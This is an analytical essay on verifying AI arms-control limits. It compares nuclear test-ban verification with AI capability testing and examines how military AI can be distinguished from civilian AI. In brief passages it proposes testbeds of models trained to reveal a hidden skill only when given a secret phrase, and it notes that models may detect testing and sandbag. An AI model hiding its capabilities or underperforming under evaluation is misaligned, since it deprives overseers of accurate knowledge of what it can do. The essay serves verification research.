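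The largest problem was that the American and Soviet test sites had different geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that seismologists had used American and French tests to work out how the size of a seismic wave relates to an explosion's yield, and had calibrated the relation for Nevada. The deep rock under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, stands on cold, old rock that transmits the waves strongly, so without a correction, Soviet explosions looked much larger than they were.

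The negotiators had expected some disputes. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Either side could ask for consultations about them. The original protocol also required each country to supply geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration. But this exchange had not begun, because neither country had ratified the treaty. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other supplied.

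In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, though it called the evidence ambiguous and said it had reached no definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). It repeated the finding in 1987.

The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but about as many American explosions did when analysts used the same method. A country that tests at exactly the limit should expect about half its tests to look slightly too large. Several statistical studies concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with the limit.

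Statistics would help less with an AI treaty, because a country might have only a few models near the limit, whereas the Soviet Union had exploded more than 200 nuclear devices. Testers can reduce some of the random error by running one model on many tasks, but those results all share the same harness and the same mistakes in elicitation.

The office also showed how independent methods reduce error. If each method has an error of a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, combining n methods gives a factor of

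2^(1/√n)

Combining two methods reduces the uncertainty in yield estimates to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce an error they all share, such as the one caused by differences in rock between test sites. The seismologists needed an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield they could measure separately to correct for that error.

The next table shows the value of better measurement. It gives the estimate at which the whole 95 per cent range lies above the limit, so an accuser could be confident of a breach.

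| Error factor | For a limit of 150 kilotons | For a limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 375 kilotons | 60 hours |
| 2 | 300 kilotons | 48 hours |
| 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 36 hours |
| 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 31 hours |

The office thought seismologists could reduce the uncertainty factor to 1.3 at the Soviet site if both countries carried out calibration explosions. It did not think the remaining error would encourage cheating, because a government could not know in advance whether random error would make a test look larger or smaller. Each additional test above the limit would raise the chance that at least one looked like a clear violation. A developer facing an AI limit would be in a better position, because it could run similar tests in private first and submit the model only in a form that passed.

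### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one nuclear explosion at each other's test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present, and the second was planned for September near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (Reagan's statement, Reagan Library, 1988). Each team brought its own equipment to both sites so they could compare their methods on the same explosions, according to *Lab-to-Lab* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

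The American method was called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a second hole beside the one that held the nuclear device and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, shortening its working length. Instruments on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened, and analysts calculated the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The method did not rely on distant seismic signals, so it could provide the separate measurement seismologists needed.

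The Nevada test cost about $25 million, similar to others at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. An American participant said his side had never seen Soviet yields before, and that the rock cores it brought home were its first Soviet geological data. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) calculated a yield of 118 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, using data from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres.

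The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The protocol provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and for both shock-wave measurement and seismic monitoring of every test above 50 kilotons.

The experiments probably helped secure ratification, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits them with making it possible. But they did not uncover the facts that ended the dispute. Studies had already found Soviet testing consistent with the limit before the first joint explosion, and the two governments had signed the INF Treaty the previous December. The experiments added a measurement that each side had made with its own instruments, which was harder for opponents at home to dismiss. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation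 Studies, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the most important result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists.

### What a joint experiment on AI would do

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* already cites the 1988 experiment as an inspiration for work on AI verification. An AI equivalent would need models of known ability in place of an explosion of known yield. Researchers could make them from open-weight models, so neither country would have to expose its best systems. They could train a skill into some copies, leave others unchanged, and train a third group to show the skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

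American and Chinese teams would test all the copies without knowing which had the hidden skill. They would first use the same questions and harness to see whether they could reproduce each other's results. Each team would then use its own best methods, and the difference between the scores would show how much elicitation matters. When the organisers revealed which models had the skill, both sides would learn how often their inspectors had missed it.

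In his War on the Rocks essay, Daley suggests rules for joint tests of monitoring that would also suit this test: threats agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published confidence intervals. For work too sensitive to publish, he would use a panel that both sides trust and release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. This would avoid publishing a full account of how to hide an ability, but outsiders would have to trust the panel.

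Later rounds could keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the inspector. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the same code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to each other. This suggests that an inspector may not have to choose between showing the developer the questions and taking the model away, though a test between rival governments would be much harder than one between willing partners.

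An AI experiment would have to be repeated far more often than the nuclear one, because new harnesses and training methods can make its calibration out of date within months. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so a calibration there remains useful for decades. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, while a nuclear device's yield does not depend on whether it is being measured.

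### Results that would decide the question

Governments could decide in advance how closely separate estimates of a model's capabilities must agree. For a 24-hour limit, they might require two teams working separately to get estimates within a factor of 1.3 of each other for most models near the limit. Meeting this standard would require new tasks. If governments commissioned 50 tasks averaging 60 hours and had three people complete each one, the work would take 9,000 hours, which one person could do in a little over four years and a modest team could do in a year.

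The inspectors would need a long run of successes to show that they can find hidden abilities. If they found the skill in 59 out of 59 models altered to hide it, both governments could be 95 per cent confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than one in 20 models altered in the same ways. The governments would still know little about whether the inspectors could find a skill hidden by a method that the test had not included.

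The cheapest way to find out whether a certificate issued at release stays accurate would be to retest old models. Each year, testers could take models from one, two and three years earlier and run them with the best harness available at the time of the retest. If scores rose by no more than a tenth, the certificate would remain a fair guide to what a model could do. If they often tripled, as Sol's did when OpenAI changed two settings, the certificate would mean very little, and inspectors would have to keep retesting every model for as long as anyone used it.

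Narrow limits may pass these trials before general ones do. Whether a program escapes a browser's protections is a yes-or-no question, and any competent team can run the same attack again to check. Governments could agree to treat a model as restricted once it had succeeded in such an attack against an agreed system. The limit would be a category, like the capability levels companies already use, but it would depend on a single result that both governments could reproduce.

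## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not show whether a hospital or an army was using it. A treaty that restricted only military AI would need some other sign of purpose. Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes of distinguishability are possible signs: physical form, development pathway, deployment pattern and speed of conversion. They scored AI as one technology, but these attributes differ for a data centre, a general-purpose model, a model fine-tuned for military work and a weapon with AI built in.

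### Looking for a line in four places

A data centre is easy to see, and one inside a military base probably does military work. But armed forces can also rent computers from commercial providers, and much of what they do with AI is office work. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office functions. Most of this work could run in any company's data centre, and the operator can switch the computers to another job by loading different software.

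A general-purpose model looks the same whoever uses it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a model that assists with medical diagnosis and could also help sort casualties on a battlefield.

Where a model runs is a better clue, since a copy on a classified network is almost certainly serving a government. But outsiders cannot see into military networks, and even the owners may not know everything that runs on them. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a WIRED investigation, published in October 2026, into a contractor's personal account with a commercial AI coding tool. The account allegedly ran for about two months inside an unclassified Pentagon network. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

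A model fine-tuned for military work differs from civilian models because it has been trained on military material. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's armed forces. Both began as open-weight Llama models from Meta. An inspector who could read the fine-tuning data would probably recognise its purpose, but the data may be secret, and the finished model file looks like any other. An army can also avoid leaving this evidence by using an unaltered commercial model and including its manuals and intelligence reports with each question.

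Weapons are the easiest of the four to recognise. Of the 26 military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, 19 are aircraft, vehicles, vessels or other hardware, and seven are software for command and targeting. But an outsider who recognises an armed drone still cannot tell whether a person or a program chooses its targets. Some loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, can switch between human and automated target selection.

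Simmons-Edler and colleagues would define the systems that need extra oversight by their behaviour. A system would qualify if it depended on machine learning, with the particular risks this brings, and the machine learning contributed to decisions about lethal force, even as advice to a human commander. The definition would cover a tool that recommends targets but not a payroll program on the same computers. It would work for a defence ministry examining its own systems, but not for a rival government, which would see neither the advice nor the code.

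The table shows where an observer could see a difference between military and civilian versions. The conversion times are rough estimates for the technical work alone.

| Object | Physical form | Development pathway | Deployment pattern | Speed of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | No line | No line | Visible if the site is on a base | Minutes to hours |
| General-purpose model | No line | No line | Visible only inside the network | Seconds |
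| Model fine-tuned for military work | No line | Visible in the training data | Visible only inside the network | Hours to days, starting from a general model |
| Weapon with AI inside | Weapon visible, AI hidden | Visible for large weapons, less so for small drones | Often visible | Hours for a small drone, years for a submarine |

Putting a converted model into service takes longer. Hickey counts the costs of military research, testing, and making the model work with weapons and existing defence systems. Testing may be the hardest step to speed up. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained to find targets in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. An army that skipped the tests would therefore be taking a risk, though a government at war might accept it. The delay helps a rival only if it can see the preparations, most of which happen indoors on computers.

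### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so enforcing it does not require inspecting armies.

If a system has both military and civilian uses, the Act covers only the civilian ones. Suppose a company sells a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs to a roads agency and an army. Because the program is not exclusively military, the company must meet whatever duties the Act sets for the civilian product. The army can use the program without following the Act. If the army later lent its own targeting software to the police, the Act would apply to the police's use, and the police would have to make sure the software complied.

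European regulators can distinguish civilian from military AI because they only have to find the civilian uses, which companies usually advertise. A company can escape the EU AI Act by calling a product military, but it then loses its civilian customers. Under a treaty limiting military AI, a government would instead gain by calling a system civilian, and its army could still use the system in secret. The Act therefore shows that lawmakers can define the distinction, but not that a rival government could check whether it was being followed.

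### Who counts as a military buyer

American export controls depend on the buyer as well as the product. Under a rule the Commerce Department tightened in 2020, an exporter needs a licence to send certain goods to China if it knows they are for a "military end user". The term covers the armed forces, the national police and intelligence agencies, along with any company or person whose work is intended to support military uses.

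The department publishes a list of such buyers, but it is incomplete. An exporter must check any other buyer itself, for example by looking at the buyer's owners, customers and research. The rule still applies to an exporter that ignores signs that a buyer is very probably military.

China's policy of military-civil fusion makes these enquiries much harder. The policy encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and expertise. A cloud company may have thousands of civilian customers and one contract with the navy, or rent computers to a university whose laboratory works on missiles. An exporter may find no sign of either arrangement, and the cloud company may not know what the laboratory is doing.

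Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, concludes that how easily military and civilian uses of a technology can be told apart depends on the country as well as the technology. They are harder to distinguish where the state has more control over private firms and where civilian and military industry are more closely connected. From the 1990s the United States approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. Kot argues that U.S. officials found this distinction increasingly untenable as China's civilian and military sectors merged. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

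Kot's explanation fits the sequence of events, but Kot acknowledges that it rests on one case. A government that wanted to slow China's economy would also have had reason to say that nobody could tell military buyers in China from civilian ones. American officials denied that they wanted to slow China's economy, but some of the analysts Kot quotes thought the controls went well beyond the military concerns.

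### What a supplier can forbid

Companies can also set conditions on how armed forces use their models. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested how well such conditions hold.

The Department of War began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses without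 these restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. Trump objected to a company dictating how the military fights. Anthropic says the government misused a national security law to punish it for publicly opposing these uses.

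Anthropic and the department also describe the conditions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would exclude far more of the department's work than a ban on the two uses Anthropic names.

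Anthropic has won one case and lost another. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a designation made under a law that requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

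On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the department needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

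On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

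Anthropic's conditions separated some military uses of AI from others, not military AI from civilian AI. The company accepted a good deal of military work, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

The dispute shows that a developer can build restrictions into a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version at issue, after deployment. The court upheld the designation because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A treaty might use built-in restrictions to identify a model as civilian. But a rival could not detect them without testing the model, anyone with the weights might remove them by fine-tuning, and an army could buy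 from a less restrictive supplier.

### A line around superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It would instead distinguish ordinary AI from projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could give its owner a decisive military advantage over every other country.

It expects a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish because the project would need the very largest data centres, which rivals can already observe by satellite. Superintelligence would also play no part in the economy until somebody built it, so inspections would expose less. A government could protect its other secrets by keeping the training computers away from those that run its army's AI. Drones, cyber weapons and systems that could design biological weapons might need separate agreements.

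The paper also argues that verification could be far from perfect. It describes the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In its illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It should hold back too if

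10p > 2p + (1 − p)

If racing alone is worth 2 points, this is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. If it were worth 9 points, p would have to exceed 50 per cent, and if it were worth 10 or more, no assurance would be enough.

Another example in the paper implies a much stricter test. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. A government that reasoned this way would want strong verification and a clear line to verify.

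The line would probably be blurred, because a superintelligence project is likely to yield useful products along the way. The Manhattan Project released nothing to the economy while it was under way, but today's leading AI companies sell their new models and use the revenue to develop the next ones. Hospitals, banks and armies might be using the models leading up to superintelligence before superintelligence itself entered the economy. An inspector who found a very large training run could not tell whether the developer wanted a better office assistant or a step towards superintelligence, and the developer might want both.

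A secret state project with no products would be easier to distinguish from civilian AI. For a company that sells its models, the only workable dividing line would be the size of the training run, whatever its purpose, which is a compute limit. The paper admits in a footnote that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a run across many sites or do the same work with much less computation.

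### One limit for both uses

Negotiators could apply one limit to military and civilian AI without distinguishing between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped both military and civilian nuclear explosions at 150 kilotons. This would also close a loophole. If a treaty allowed an army 2,500 chips in a country that had 50,000, the army could take over the civilian chips in a crisis and soon have 20 times its limit. A cap of 50,000 on the whole country would already count those chips.

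Armed forces would have to accept checks at their own data centres, because an exempt military site would be the obvious place to hide forbidden chips or models. They would also give up the chance to build a secret model far better than anything on sale. For now they may be giving up less than it appears, since the Pentagon has relied on commercial models even in wartime. But a government that expects AI to decide the outcome of the next war would find that hard to promise.

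A numerical limit on general-purpose AI would bind hospitals and banks as well as militaries, and data centre operators would have to keep records for inspectors even if they had no military customers. A ceiling just above today's best models would do little harm at first, but the harm would grow with each improvement that developers were not allowed to make. The ceiling would hurt a country with a large commercial AI industry more than one without.

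### Putting inspectors to the test

Governments could measure how well inspectors tell military AI work from civilian work. An organiser would run both kinds on similar computers and ask inspectors to label each job. The inspectors would first see only satellite images and electricity readings, then software records, then the models and fine-tuning data, and finally the users' questions. With 100 jobs, half of them military, guessing would usually produce between 40 and 60 correct labels. The organiser would also record which secrets the inspectors learned at each stage. If they could sort the jobs reliably before seeing anything sensitive, Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI would be wrong.

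Inspectors would need a very high score, because most jobs in a real data centre are civilian. Suppose 10 jobs out of 1,000 are military, and inspectors label 90 per cent of each kind correctly. They would find nine military jobs but also label 99 civilian jobs as military, so 11 out of every 12 jobs they labelled military would be civilian. The organiser should then repeat the trial with owners who are trying to disguise their military work, since a government breaking a treaty would do the same.

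A timed exercise could measure how quickly a military can convert civilian AI to its own use. A military unit would receive an unaltered commercial model and an unfamiliar task, such as planning supplies for a brigade, and observers would record how long the unit took to get reliable results. If this took months even in a hurry, and outsiders could detect the preparations, a rival would have some warning. Keeping civilian and military AI apart in peacetime would provide almost no warning if the unit needed only a weekend.

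To test whether superintelligence projects can be told apart from commercial ones, researchers could list the largest known training runs each year and count how many led to a product on sale within 12 months. If nearly all did, inspectors would have no separate class of project to look for. If developers began to keep the results of their largest runs for themselves, the two kinds of project would be easier to tell apart, and other governments would have more reason to want them distinguished.
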